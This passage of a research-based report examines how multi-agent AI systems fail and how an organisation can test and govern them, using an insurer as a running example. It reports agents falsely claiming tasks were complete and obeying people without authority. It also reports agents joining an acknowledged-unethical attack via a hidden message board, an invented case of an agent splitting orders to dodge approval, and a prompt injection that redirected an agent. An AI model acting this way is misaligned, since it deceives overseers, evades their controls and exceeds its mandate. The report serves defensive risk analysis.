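|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting differently from the stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 24% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

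The shares add up to 100%, so they describe the mix of failures and not the proportion of tasks in which each one occurred.

Reid and colleagues cite the 32% as evidence that about a third of failures are miscoordination between agents. That is probably too high for failures that need a second agent, because an agent working alone can also act differently from its stated reasoning or drift off its task. Three kinds of failure come closest to a breakdown between two agents: failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information. Together they account for about 10% of failures. In one such case, an agent that handled a phone's apps did not tell its supervisor what format a username had to take. The supervisor didn't ask, and kept trying to log in until the task failed.

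Most of the traces came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and other models of that period or earlier. The newest model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. The overall failure rates are therefore a poor guide to what an organisation would see in late 2026. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to agents that diagnose problems and found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, failed less often than the open model GPT-OSS-120B but still produced the same kinds of failure.

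Cemri and colleagues improved ChatDev, a multi-agent system that imitates a software company, without changing its model, so they doubt that better models alone will solve the problem. Giving ChatDev's agents clearer roles raised its success rate by 9.4%, and checking the result against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%. Many tasks still failed after these changes, which suggests that the system's design and the model's quality both matter.

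### The same mistake in different models

The insurer's five checkers, which shared a blind spot, were an example of monoculture collapse. Agents built on the same model have learned from the same data in the same way, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead the others, even if they never exchange a message. When they all agree on a wrong answer, the system may report it with high confidence.

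Buying models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another 12,032. When two of the 71 models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For the 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

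The comparison with random choice exaggerates the similarity somewhat, since one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. But an organisation that uses one model to check another has the same problem whatever the cause. Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers. A judge overrated models less accurate than itself, partly because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

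Accurate models shared more of their errors than inaccurate ones, even when the models came from different companies. A second model is therefore less likely to catch the mistakes that a better model still makes.

Models from 2026 still fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Of 330 mathematics problems, every model got the same 17 wrong, or 5.2%. An estimate based on how often pairs of models failed together would have predicted only 2.1%. Pairwise figures can therefore understate how often a whole group fails at once, making the group look safer than it is.

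Chen's result is based on only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 may also have faulty answer keys, which would make every model appear wrong. The paper is a preprint by a single author at a company. Still, Chen also found that all the models failed on the same 7.9% of programming tasks.

The form of a question also mattered. When Chen removed the multiple-choice options from a set of difficult science questions, every model failed on the same 12.7% of them. With options, at least one model in a large group is likely to guess correctly. The insurer's intake agent has no options to choose from when it reads an amount from an invoice, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often its checkers would all miss the same error.

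### Agreement that spreads

Conformity bias also produces false agreement. One agent confidently states a wrong answer. A second agent, running on a model trained to be agreeable to users, drops its own answer and adopts the first agent's. A third agent sees that the other two agree and has even more reason to follow. The group can end up unanimous even though no agent had strong grounds for the answer at the start.

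Conformity and monoculture need different remedies. If agents vote without seeing one another's answers, they can't conform, but they may still share an error. If they run on different models, they may start with different answers but lose that advantage when they discuss the question before voting.

In their 2026 study, Reid and colleagues cite two sets of experiments on conformity. Weng and colleagues found substantial conformity across a range of leading models. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent's tendency to conform was strongly related to its confidence in its first answer. Estornell and Liu similarly found in 2024 that debates between similar models tended to settle on the majority's view. If the majority shares a misconception, adding more agents of the same kind strengthens it.

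*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* gives a 2026 example of discussion making a group worse. One agent, in the minority, had the right view, but the group abandoned it after the agents criticised one another's work. A single case is weak evidence of how often this happens. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests that newer agents also follow a group in less artificial conditions, since most of the agents active on the message board joined in, even though many acknowledged that the attack was unethical.

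Most conformity tests measure how easily an agent switches to a wrong answer but, as Reid and colleagues point out, not how hard it is to change the answer back. In the AI Village, the agents kept looking for the invented list after people had corrected them several times, so an organisation can't assume that one correction from an employee will end a false consensus.

### Wrong assumptions about other agents

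Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, want and are likely to do. An agent that lacks this ability may fail to pass on information another agent needs, or may plan as if nobody else will react to the same events.

Reid and colleagues illustrate this with three agents at a retailer. The first predicts that a TikTok trend will raise demand for old games consoles by 300%, and tells the other two. The second orders large quantities, assuming prices will stay the same. The third raises prices by 250%. Customers stop buying just as the consoles arrive, and the retailer is left with a warehouse full of them. The second and third agents each respond sensibly to the forecast, but neither allows for the other's response.

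This example could have a simpler explanation than a deficient theory of mind. If nobody told the ordering agent that a pricing agent existed, even a very capable person in its position would have made the same mistake. To test this, an experimenter would have to tell the ordering agent about the pricing agent and see whether the order changed.

Cemri and colleagues interpret the communication failures in their traces as a collapse of theory of mind, because the failures occurred even among agents in the same system that communicated in ordinary language. But their labels describe what the agents did, and several causes can produce the same behaviour. An agent that leaves out a username format may have misjudged what the supervisor knew, or it may have lost the format from its working memory. Nobody seems to have measured how often a deficient theory of mind causes failures in business systems,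 with either old or new models.

### Agents with conflicting targets

Agents can also cause harm by doing their own jobs well. In Reid and colleagues' example, a retailer has one agent that keeps products in stock and another that limits the money tied up in unsold goods. Product X sometimes sells out, so the inventory agent raises its orders to keep three months of stock in reserve. The cash-flow agent starts delaying purchases. The inventory agent responds by marking every order "critical", so the cash-flow agent requires the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000. The inventory agent then splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999.

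A $100,000 order would now arrive as eleven purchases, none of which the finance chief would see. The retailer loses its bulk discounts, runs out of some products and overstocks others. Both agents can still report good results on their own measures. They competed without being told to because the retailer gave them targets they could not both fully meet, and each adapted to the other's last move.

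The steps are plausible because people in rival departments behave this way, but the example is invented, and Reid and colleagues don't give a measured rate for agents. Agents may not always put their own targets first. During the July attack, some of OpenAI's agents ran experiments for the group that would probably ruin their own tasks. This also caused harm, but it is nearly the opposite of the behaviour in the retailer example.

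Few organisations face this failure yet, because connected departmental agents are still mostly predicted rather than in use. An organisation that plans to connect its departments' agents should expect conflicts wherever two departments already disagree about money or stock, since each agent will probably inherit its department's targets.

### When several agents do better than one

Connecting agents can also reduce errors. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron and colleagues had agents write several versions of the same program and used the majority output of three versions. The average number of failures fell from about 387 to 131. In Cemri and colleagues' traces, systems with a dedicated checking agent generally had fewer total failures.

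How much a vote helps depends on how many errors the agents share. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a formula for this. Let *ε* be the error rate of one agent and *ρ* the share of cases in which all the agents succeed or fail together. In the remaining cases their errors are independent. The error rate of a majority vote among *N* agents is then:

vote error = *ρε* + (1 − *ρ*) × probability that more than half of *N* independent agents are wrong

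Suppose each agent's error rate *ε* is 10% and *ρ* is 20%. A vote among three agents is then wrong 4.2% of the time, and a vote among five is wrong 2.7% of the time. Adding more agents cannot bring the rate below *ρε*, which is 2% here, so most of the possible reduction comes from going from one agent to three.

If the organisation can check whether an answer is correct, it can let three agents try and keep any answer that passes, instead of taking a vote. With a perfect check, the error rate in this example would be 2.1%, half that of the three-agent vote. But if the check recognises a correct answer only 95% of the time, the error rate rises to 7%, and the vote is better. Programmers can often run code to see whether it works, which may be one reason coding tools were the first to use several agents routinely. The insurer can check whether an invoice's items add up to its total, but it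 has no equally simple check for whether a policy covers a storm.

Votes also work better when wrong answers differ. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that in open-ended problems the correct answer can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong ones are scattered. But in a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of them, but it was often outvoted.

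Software shows a similar pattern. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), voting achieved less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, and no combination of models beat the best single one. This is compatible with Ron and colleagues' result, because a vote can be much better than the average version without being better than the best. An organisation may therefore gain little from a vote if it knows which model is best at its task, but otherwise a vote can protect it against picking a bad one.

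Chen tried four methods of choosing a model for each question by predicting which of 15 models would answer it correctly, and none did meaningfully better than always using the best single model. Groups of different models beat repeated answers from one model when the models were of similar quality. The evidence therefore favours a few good models that fail on different inputs over many similar agents, and an independent check over either when one is available.

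### From possible to frequent

Experiments in realistic settings can show that a failure is possible without showing how common it is. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, file storage, a shared chat service and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6, both released in early 2026. For two weeks, 20 researchers worked with the agents and tried to make them fail.

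Researchers have described eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. Several reported that they had completed a task when they hadn't. One agent was trying to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting email, so it disabled its email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. The agents also resisted some attacks, for example by refusing to help forge an email.

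The eleven cases show that these failures can occur with recent models, which is all that Shapira and colleagues claim. Dividing eleven by the number of conversations would not give a valid failure rate, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and the agents had far more freedom than a careful company would allow. People initiated most of the agents' actions, so the study also contains less interaction between agents than its setting might suggest.

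Even studies that count failures systematically don't provide a rate that an organisation can adopt. On the same programming tasks, the MetaGPT system had 60% to 68% fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. Results from one system would therefore have misled an organisation about which failures to prepare for in the other.

A labelled failure may be harmless. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, agents using Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of the successful traces and 59% of the failed ones. Some repetition may be a normal part of an investigation. Missing or poor verification, by contrast, was strongly associated with failed tasks.

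Laboratory results are most useful to the insurer as one half of a calculation. An experimenter who studies cascades usually plants an error and records how often the next agent accepts it. In use, somebody also has to find out how often such an error arises:

failures in use = chances for the failure to occur × probability that it occurs when it has the chance

Suppose an experiment shows that the assessment agent accepts 90% of misread invoices, and the insurer processes 10,000 invoices a month. If the intake agent misreads one invoice in 500, 18 of the 20 misread invoices get past the assessment agent each month. If it misreads one in 10,000, about one a month gets through. The experiment doesn't measure how often the intake agent misreads invoices, and the insurer can learn that only from its own claims.

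## How can a system be assessed, and a deployment decided, without incident data?

An organisation without incident data can test its agents in stages, starting where mistakes do no harm and giving them more real work as the evidence improves. Testing gives a provisional failure rate, which the organisation then corrects using a pilot on real cases. The decision to deploy also depends on who would be harmed and whether the organisation could undo the harm.

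### When a test result deserves trust

A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure and its results support the conclusions people draw from them. Validity is central to Reid and colleagues' 2025 advice on risk analysis because scientists have no theory of language models good enough to check test results against. Following Salaudeen and colleagues, Reid and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity, which the examples below apply to the insurer.

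| Kind of validity | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | The test claims include only typed invoices, so nobody learns how the agents hand over a handwritten one |
| Criterion | Does the result agree with an accepted standard or with real outcomes? | A set of agents that makes fewer errors in testing also makes fewer on real claims |
| Construct | Does the test measure the quality itself or a poor stand-in? | The insurer counts how often the assessment agent agrees with the intake agent, but the two may share an error |
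| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Agents that cope with 300 claims a day may lose track of cases after a storm |
| Consequential | What happens if people act on the result and it is wrong? | The insurer stops checking refusals because of a good score that measured only payments |

Criterion validity is the hardest kind of validity to establish without incident data. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents, it includes whether a score predicts performance in deployment, which an organisation can confirm only by deploying the system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves criterion validity out of its review because the field has no gold-standard measures to compare a test with.

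A poor proxy measure can hide a serious problem. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tested agents whose tools were made to fail, often permanently. The average quality score for the agents' work fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, yet the larger of the two models tested still had a completion rate of 91.1%. A team that counted only completed tasks would have missed most of the decline in quality.

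### Four stages of testing

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages, each with more exposure to harm than the one before. In a simulation, the real agents work in an invented environment. In isolated testing, they face realistic conditions but can't affect anything outside the test. In a limited pilot, they do a small amount of real work under close human oversight. In monitored deployment, they do the whole job while the organisation watches for known failures and keeps open channels, such as customer feedback, that may reveal unknown ones.

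The results of each stage should agree with those of the stages before it, and the organisation should investigate any discrepancy before it continues. Reid and colleagues don't set thresholds. The insurer could use conditions like these:

| Stage | What the insurer runs | What permits the next step | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | All three agents on invented claims | Failure rates stay stable over many runs and small changes in wording | A trivial change in a prompt changes the results |
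| Isolated testing | The agents on copies of old claims, with a dummy payment system | The failure rate is close to the simulated one, and the agents stop when a record is incomplete | A kind of failure that the simulation never produced, or any contact with the outside |
| Limited pilot | 400 real claims, with an employee checking every result | The estimated failure rate is acceptable, and staff can explain each failure | More failures than the estimate allows for, or one that nobody can explain |
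| Monitored deployment | All eligible claims, with a payment limit | The insurer may raise the limit if the rate holds | A rising failure rate or a new model from the supplier |

The insurer should write the conditions down before each stage begins. Once it has announced a launch date, its managers will be tempted to find a reason why a bad result doesn't count.

How far back in testing the system goes depends on what went wrong. If the intake agent misreads one unfamiliar invoice layout, the insurer can fix the fault and repeat the isolated tests with that layout included. If the agents turn out to communicate through a shared folder that the simulation left out, the simulation didn't represent the actual system, and its results no longer support any of the later stages.

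A pilot can also go well because of the extra human involvement, which Reid and colleagues warn may hide coordination problems until people step back. If an employee corrects the intake agent's record before the assessment agent sees it, the pilot won't reveal the failure it was meant to find. It would be better for the employee to let the agents finish the claim, then check the result just before payment.

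### Experiments in place of a history

Repeated simulation is the closest substitute for a record of real use. A single run is weak evidence because agents behave differently from run to run. The simulated agents need the same prompts, tools and controls they will have in deployment. Reid and colleagues suggest rewording the prompts, while keeping their meaning, to see whether the failure rate changes.

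The main weakness of simulation is that its results may not hold in deployment. Short runs miss behaviour that develops as agents adapt to one another, and invented claimants probably send tidier documents than real ones. Adding detail only partly helps, because a more detailed simulation costs more to run and has more settings to match to the real organisation. Reid and colleagues (2026) note that each added agent multiplies the number of possible states, so testers tend to simplify and the gap between test and deployment stays wide.

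Fault injection means damaging a message or a tool on purpose and watching what the other agents do. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran more than 29,000 trials across 100 tasks, three arrangements of agents and three model configurations. They delayed, removed or altered messages between agents. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, about 80% ended in a failed task.

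Of the failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The share was 76.2% when the fault had removed part of a message's content. A missing message is fairly easy to notice, but one that has lost two of its five facts is harder to spot because it still looks like an ordinary message. To test for this, the insurer could delete the date of loss from some of the intake agent's records and count how often the assessment agent asks for it.

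The system's layout mattered more than the model. Switching to a flat layout fixed between 19% and 27% of failed runs, while changing the model fixed at most 4.5%. Almost all of the flat layout's advantage came at the handoff where an agent passes its evidence to the agent that checks or decides. When that message was lost, the flat layout's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than that of a chain or a hierarchy, mainly because the evidence could still arrive by another route. The difference was less than one point at the two earlier handoffs. The insurer's agents form a chain, so the insurer could try giving the assessment agent access to the original invoice as well as the intake agent's record.

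Fault injection is easy to repeat. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that records faulty and normal runs in the same format, so that testers can compare them step by step. However, the tester decides how often the fault occurs, so the 80% figure is not a failure rate for ordinary use.

Red teaming goes further by searching for the conditions under which a system fails worst. A red team might give two agents contradictory goals, withhold information from one of them or add an agent that malfunctions. In the example of the manufacturer whose forecasting agent reads 10,500 as 105,000, Reid and colleagues would introduce that error in an isolated test and add up what the other agents spend because of it. They would then show the resulting plans to a supply-chain manager and time how long the manager takes to trace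 the problem to the forecast.

Because developers have a deadline to meet, Reid and colleagues want the red team either to be independent of the developers or to have a real incentive to find faults. A successful attack doesn't show how often the system will fail, and an unsuccessful one is hard to interpret because the team may have lacked time or imagination.

### Judgement and the organisation's own records

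In a structured hazard analysis, people go through the design before the system runs and ask the same questions at every step. At each handoff, the insurer's staff would ask what happens if the record is missing, late, duplicated, incomplete or wrong, who would notice, and whether any other agent could do the job. They could base their questions on the work of Zhou and colleagues, who drew on 31 standards and studies to sort communication faults and their effects into 29 categories.

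The method is good at finding single points of failure. It is weak on behaviour that develops over many exchanges, because no single step contains that behaviour. It also covers only the links people know about, so it would have missed the message board that OpenAI's agents built in a package service.

Experts can estimate quantities that nobody has measured. However, few people have watched a multi-agent system for long, and experience with human staff can mislead them. Reid and colleagues point out that people expect someone who excels at physics to be a competent mathematician, but that this kind of inference doesn't necessarily hold for a language model. The insurer can check how reliable its experts' estimates are by asking them to predict the results of a simulation before running it.

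The insurer's own near misses and contained failures are the most relevant evidence, because they come from its own claims. Before launch, it has only those of its human staff, but it can test the agents on old claims that staff got wrong and later corrected. After launch, Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known near misses into the queue of cases that people review. If reviewers find 90% of the errors when they have plenty of time but only 50% under a normal workload, the insurer knows that they are missing errors because of their workload. But these records include only what somebody noticed, and agents make mistakes that people don't.

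A language model can be instructed to judge another system's output, for example by labelling whether a handoff lost information, and it can read far more than people can. Reid and colleagues advise calibrating such a judge by comparing its labels with people's on a representative sample, and repeating this whenever the judge, the agents' models, their tasks or the links between agents change.

A judge that does well in calibration can still perform badly when failures are rare. Cemri and colleagues' judge found 77% of failures, and 83% of its reports were correct, but it worked on systems that failed often. Suppose a judge with the same 77% detection rate checks 10,000 claims, of which 20 contain a misread invoice, and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It finds about 15 of the 20 and raises about 100 false alarms, so only 13% of its reports are correct. A random sample of 500 claims for calibration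 would contain about one failure, so the insurer would have to plant failures in the sample.

The main weakness of judges is that they may make the same mistakes as the agents, particularly if both run on similar models. Agents trained to score well with a judge may learn to exploit its blind spots.

### From a simulated rate to a pilot

Suppose the insurer simulates 10,000 claims and a misread invoice reaches payment in 20 of them, a failure rate of 0.2%. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated rate by a safety factor to allow for differences between the simulation and real use. They recommend a small factor for a well-validated simulation of a constrained setting and a larger one for a complex setting. A factor of 5 would raise the insurer's estimate to 1%.

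That figure alone doesn't show how readily the insurer should change its mind. A Beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a rate, can express both. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the sum *a* + *b* works like a number of claims already observed. Beta(1, 99) therefore has a mean of 1% and carries the weight of 100 claims with one failure. After a pilot of *n* claims with *f* failures, the estimate is:

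new mean = (*a* + *f*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

If the pilot covers 400 claims and none fails, the mean falls to 1/500, or 0.2%. With two failures, it is 3/500, or 0.6%. At 10,000 claims a month, these rates mean 20 and 60 misread invoices. The clean pilot returns the estimate to the simulated rate only by coincidence, so the match doesn't confirm the simulation. Even after the clean pilot, the distribution gives a 5% chance that the true rate is above 0.6%.

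The factor and the weight are both judgements. Nobody has measured how much worse agents generally perform in use than in simulation, so the insurer can't look the factor up. By choosing a weight of 100, it has also decided that 10,000 simulated claims are worth 100 real ones. Other choices give different answers from the same pilot:

| Safety factor and weight | Before the pilot | 400 claims, no failures | 400 claims, two failures |
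|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 5, weight 100 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Factor 10, weight 100 | 2% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Factor 5, weight 1,000 | 1% | 0.71% | 0.86% |

If the insurer uses a weight of 1,000, the pilot is unlikely to change its decision. If a result would change the decision under one reasonable weight but not under another, the insurer needs data from more claims.

The shape of the distribution matters too. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, notes that assessors can rarely justify a complete distribution. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the part of their belief that they can defend. The method then uses whichever distribution compatible with that statement leads to the most cautious conclusion.

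The insurer's Beta(1, 99) prior implies an 18% chance that the failure rate is below 0.2%. If the insurer keeps the whole distribution, 400 claims without a failure make it 99% confident that the rate is no higher than 1%. If it can defend only the 18% figure, the same claims make it about 85% confident. The 14-point difference comes from the rest of the distribution, which it chose for convenience.

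The calculation also assumes that claims fail independently and that somebody notices every failure. If the employee checking the pilot misses half of the misread invoices, 400 clean claims count for only about 200, and the mean falls to 0.33% instead of 0.2%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that when tests are correlated, an assessor should in some cases have less confidence after a run without failures than after a run with a few. One possible explanation is that tests that all repeated the same easy case would also produce a perfect record.

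### How large the next step should be

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method that Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping". The method ties each stage of a deployment to a cautious prediction of how long the system will run without failing. Exposure starts small and grows as safe operation improves the prediction.

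In a simpler version, the insurer could allow four expected misread invoices per step, which would cost $37,800 if nobody caught them. At an estimated misread rate of 1%, the first step can be the pilot of 400 claims. If the pilot has no misreads, the estimate falls to 0.2% and the next step can be 2,000 claims. If those have none either, the estimate falls to 0.04% and the next step can be a full month of 10,000 claims. If the pilot has two misreads instead, the next step would be about 670 claims.

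By then the insurer could also stop having an employee check every claim, because the estimated error rate would be below about one in 1,900, the rate at which the check saves as much as it costs. But if the true rate is the simulated 0.2%, about five misread invoices should turn up in the first 2,400 claims, and the insurer would have good reason to keep the check. Each misread invoice adds about 1,900 to the number of clean claims the insurer needs before it can stop checking. Salako and Zhao likewise find that each additional failure greatly increases the amount of testing required.

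A new model from the supplier weakens all of this evidence, because the 400 claims show how the old model behaved. If the insurer ignores those claims, its estimate returns to 1%, which itself came from a simulation of the old model. If it counts each old claim as a quarter of a new one, the estimate after a clean pilot is 0.5%, but the choice of a quarter is another judgement. Researchers on autonomous vehicles have a method for carrying evidence across a software change, but it assumes that the change was an improvement, and the insurer would have to test the new model to check that. It should at least repeat the simulation and the isolated tests, then run another small pilot.

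### Why conventional sign-off gets stuck

In conventional risk management, an assessor approves a new activity before it starts, based on a complete description of what it involves. According to Reid and colleagues' 2026 study, no assessor can list everything a broadly capable agent might do, so many agent systems never leave the experimental stage.

Quinton Anderson, one of the people Reid and colleagues consulted, regards this as an old management problem described in new terms, because organisations have always had to get useful work out of complex systems without predicting every interaction. In *From Model Risk to Agent Risk*, he argues that they should govern the authority they delegate to agents over time rather than try to prove that a system is safe at one moment. He notes that SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk, has no section on the limits of an agent's decisions.

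Developers of self-driving cars faced a similar problem. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that only large-scale deployment can produce enough data to settle whether a car is safe, but that without that data the uncertainty is too great to justify large-scale deployment. The paper proposes combining testing with sound engineering, feedback after launch and a safety culture, and accepting that some uncertainty will remain at the time of the decision.

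The insurer has an easier problem than a carmaker because it can have an employee check the agents' decisions before it pays. But someone still has to decide when to end those checks.

### Whether to deploy or wait

Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the immaturity of their methods was no reason for organisations to delay. That is easier to accept for some actions than for others. An overpayment of $9,450 costs the insurer money, some of which it may recover. A wrongly refused claim after a flood harms a family that may need the money for somewhere to live. The insurer can reverse the decision if the family complains, but by then the family will have gone weeks without the money, and some customers will never complain. If an agent sends one customer's medical records to another, the insurer can't reverse the disclosure.

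Proceeding in stages suits payments, because the harm is mostly reversible and falls on the insurer, which chose to take the risk. The insurer would also learn little by waiting, since it can only find out how often its agents misread its customers' invoices from its own claims. The argument is much weaker for refusals, because the harm falls on customers, few of whom would have agreed to the experiment.

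An organisation can also narrow what the agents may do until an assessor can approve the system in the ordinary way. The insurer might let the payment agent pay only claims for spoiled food, up to $1,000 each, and only to the account on file. An invoice for $1,050 misread as $10,500 would then go to an employee, and the assessor would know the largest possible loss on any claim without predicting what the agents will do. Reid and colleagues accept that organisations can get a lot of value this way, but it limits them to fairly procedural work. It also limits what they learn, because a year of small food claims is poor evidence about storm damage. The insurer would need a new pilot before widening the agents' task.

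Reid and colleagues also raise the possibility of treating an agent like an apprentice, who earns more authority by building a track record. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues for optimism because people have always delegated work to others whose goals might differ from their own, and have developed many ways to supervise them. These methods take resources and are imperfect, but most people are comfortable hiring others.

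The comparison with an apprentice holds for supervision but not for accountability. The threat of losing a job or a reputation can deter an apprentice but not an agent, so a named person has to answer for what the agent does. An agent's behaviour may also change suddenly when the supplier updates the model. And a hundred copies of an agent can all make the same mistake at once, whereas a careless apprentice spoils one piece of work at a time. The insurer should therefore extend an agent's authority in smaller steps than it would for a person, and withdraw it when the model changes. An agent's record can justify authority over larger payments, where mistakes are recoverable. It is a weaker reason to let agents refuse claims, because customers harmed by a wrong refusal may not report it, which would make the record look better than it should.

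Reid and colleagues also mention the option of approving an agent's plans instead of the agent. An employee would read what the agents intend to do with an unusual claim before they do it. This avoids having to list every possible action in advance, but an employee has to review every plan, which would be too slow for 10,000 claims a month.

If the insurer waits, it avoids the agents' mistakes, but its staff keep making their own. If staff misread one invoice in 200 and the agents would misread only one in 500, delay would cost money. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the agents with human teams. They also recommend a comparison with a single agent, since the insurer may not need three.

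If the insurer delays deployment, it would learn much more by running the agents on copies of real claims, while its staff continue to make the decisions, than by waiting for other firms to publish their failures. It may learn very little from those firms because they have the same reasons to keep quiet. After a month of running the agents this way, it could compare 10,000 results with its staff's decisions without having exposed any customer to the agents' errors. The comparison would not show how claimants react to the agents' decisions, or how staff behave once they start to rely on the agents.

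Waiting in this way is probably the best choice for refusals. The insurer loses little by keeping a person in charge of them, and each month of comparison helps it learn how often the agents would have refused a valid claim. It already has enough evidence to begin a pilot for small payments, provided it has decided beforehand what would make it stop the pilot.

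## What should a first governance framework cover?

A first governance framework should record which agents an organisation runs and how they affect one another. It should name the person responsible for the whole system and set out what each agent may do, who can stop it and when to test it again. Because data on failures is scarce, it should also list untested assumptions and keep tight limits on the agents until there is evidence for relaxing them. An organisation can enforce less of this alone when its agents deal with agents run by others.

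### How far one organisation's control reaches

Reid and colleagues (2026) sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment and follow rules that they set together or accept from a platform. In an open environment, no common rules bind the agents.

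| Tier | Example at the insurer | Grounds for trusting the other agent | Who can act when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | The intake, assessment and payment agents | The insurer configured it | The insurer |
| Federated | Repair firms' agents send invoices through a shared claims platform | The platform checks who runs it, and a contract binds the firm | The firm that runs it and the platform |
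| Open | A customer's personal agent files a claim on the website | None, unless both sides use a public identity standard | Possibly nobody the insurer can reach |

The insurer can stop all three of its own agents as soon as it finds a fault. If a repair firm's agent sends a wrong amount, the insurer can reject the invoice, but only the firm can fix the agent. If the insurer's agent accepts a quote by mistake, the firm may have ordered the parts before anybody notices. The insurer then needs the firm's consent or a dispute process to cancel the deal.

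An organisation chooses its tier by deciding where to deploy its agents, but it can end up in another tier without noticing, for example when customers start sending their own agents. Reid and colleagues put such a system in the federated tier if the organisation can rely on customers to follow its terms of use, and in the open tier if it can't.

Outsiders can also draw an agent across the boundary on purpose. Security researchers at Zenity Labs used a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads, to make an OpenClaw agent open a new chat connection and take messages from a bot that the attacker controlled. The insurer can reduce this danger by letting its agents connect only to services on a fixed list, so that a web address in a claim can't lead them to a new service.

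In an open environment, an organisation can give its agents so few tools that a hostile counterparty gains little by manipulating them, or it can adopt voluntary identity standards and deal only with agents that do the same. The technical standards exist, but Reid and colleagues find that no widely trusted body issues identities to agents yet. A first framework should therefore assume that the organisation will restrict its agents' tools.

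### Four practices and four types of control

Reid and colleagues concentrate on four practices that get harder when agents interact:

- Attribution means working out which agent caused an outcome and on whose behalf.
- Authorisation means making sure that each agent has a mandate from somebody entitled to give it.
- Oversight means that people can see and understand what the agents are doing, and can intervene.
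- Evaluation means establishing whether the system is fit for its purpose, both before launch and afterwards.

When several agents work together, steps that are each reasonable may together cause harm. An agent may obey another agent that had no authority to give the order. The agents may do more than reviewers can check, and agents that pass tests individually may still fail when combined.

All four practices get even harder when some of the agents belong to another company. Each company has its own logs and usually can't put another company's agents into its test environment. It may also be unable to undo what its own agent has agreed to. In an example from the 2026 study, a company authorises a procurement agent to spend $20,000, realises it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above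 the new limit. Because the seller is another company, the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

The study also distinguishes four types of control, shown here with the $1,050 invoice that the intake agent records as $10,500.

| Type | What it does | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Stops a failure from happening | Software compares the recorded amount with the sum of the items on the invoice |
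| Recovery | Detects a failure under way and limits the harm | The payment waits overnight, so staff can cancel it |
| Assurance | Checks that the other controls work | Staff plant wrong amounts and count how many get through |
| Foundational | Supplies what the other controls depend on | Each agent has its own login, so staff can block one without blocking all three |

Reid and colleagues don't prescribe a particular set of controls, because the right choice depends on the harm a failure could do and what each control costs. But an insurer with only prevention controls wouldn't know when they had stopped working.

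### The agents, the links and the owner

An organisation can't limit or switch off an agent it has forgotten about. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) calls the uncontrolled spread of agents "agent sprawl". Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a central system that gives every agent its own identity, tracks its permissions and removes identities that are no longer needed.

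In a multi-agent system, the inventory also has to include the links between agents. OpenAI's agents communicated through a package service that would not have appeared on any list of agents. The insurer should list its two handoffs and every folder, database and calendar that more than one agent can access.

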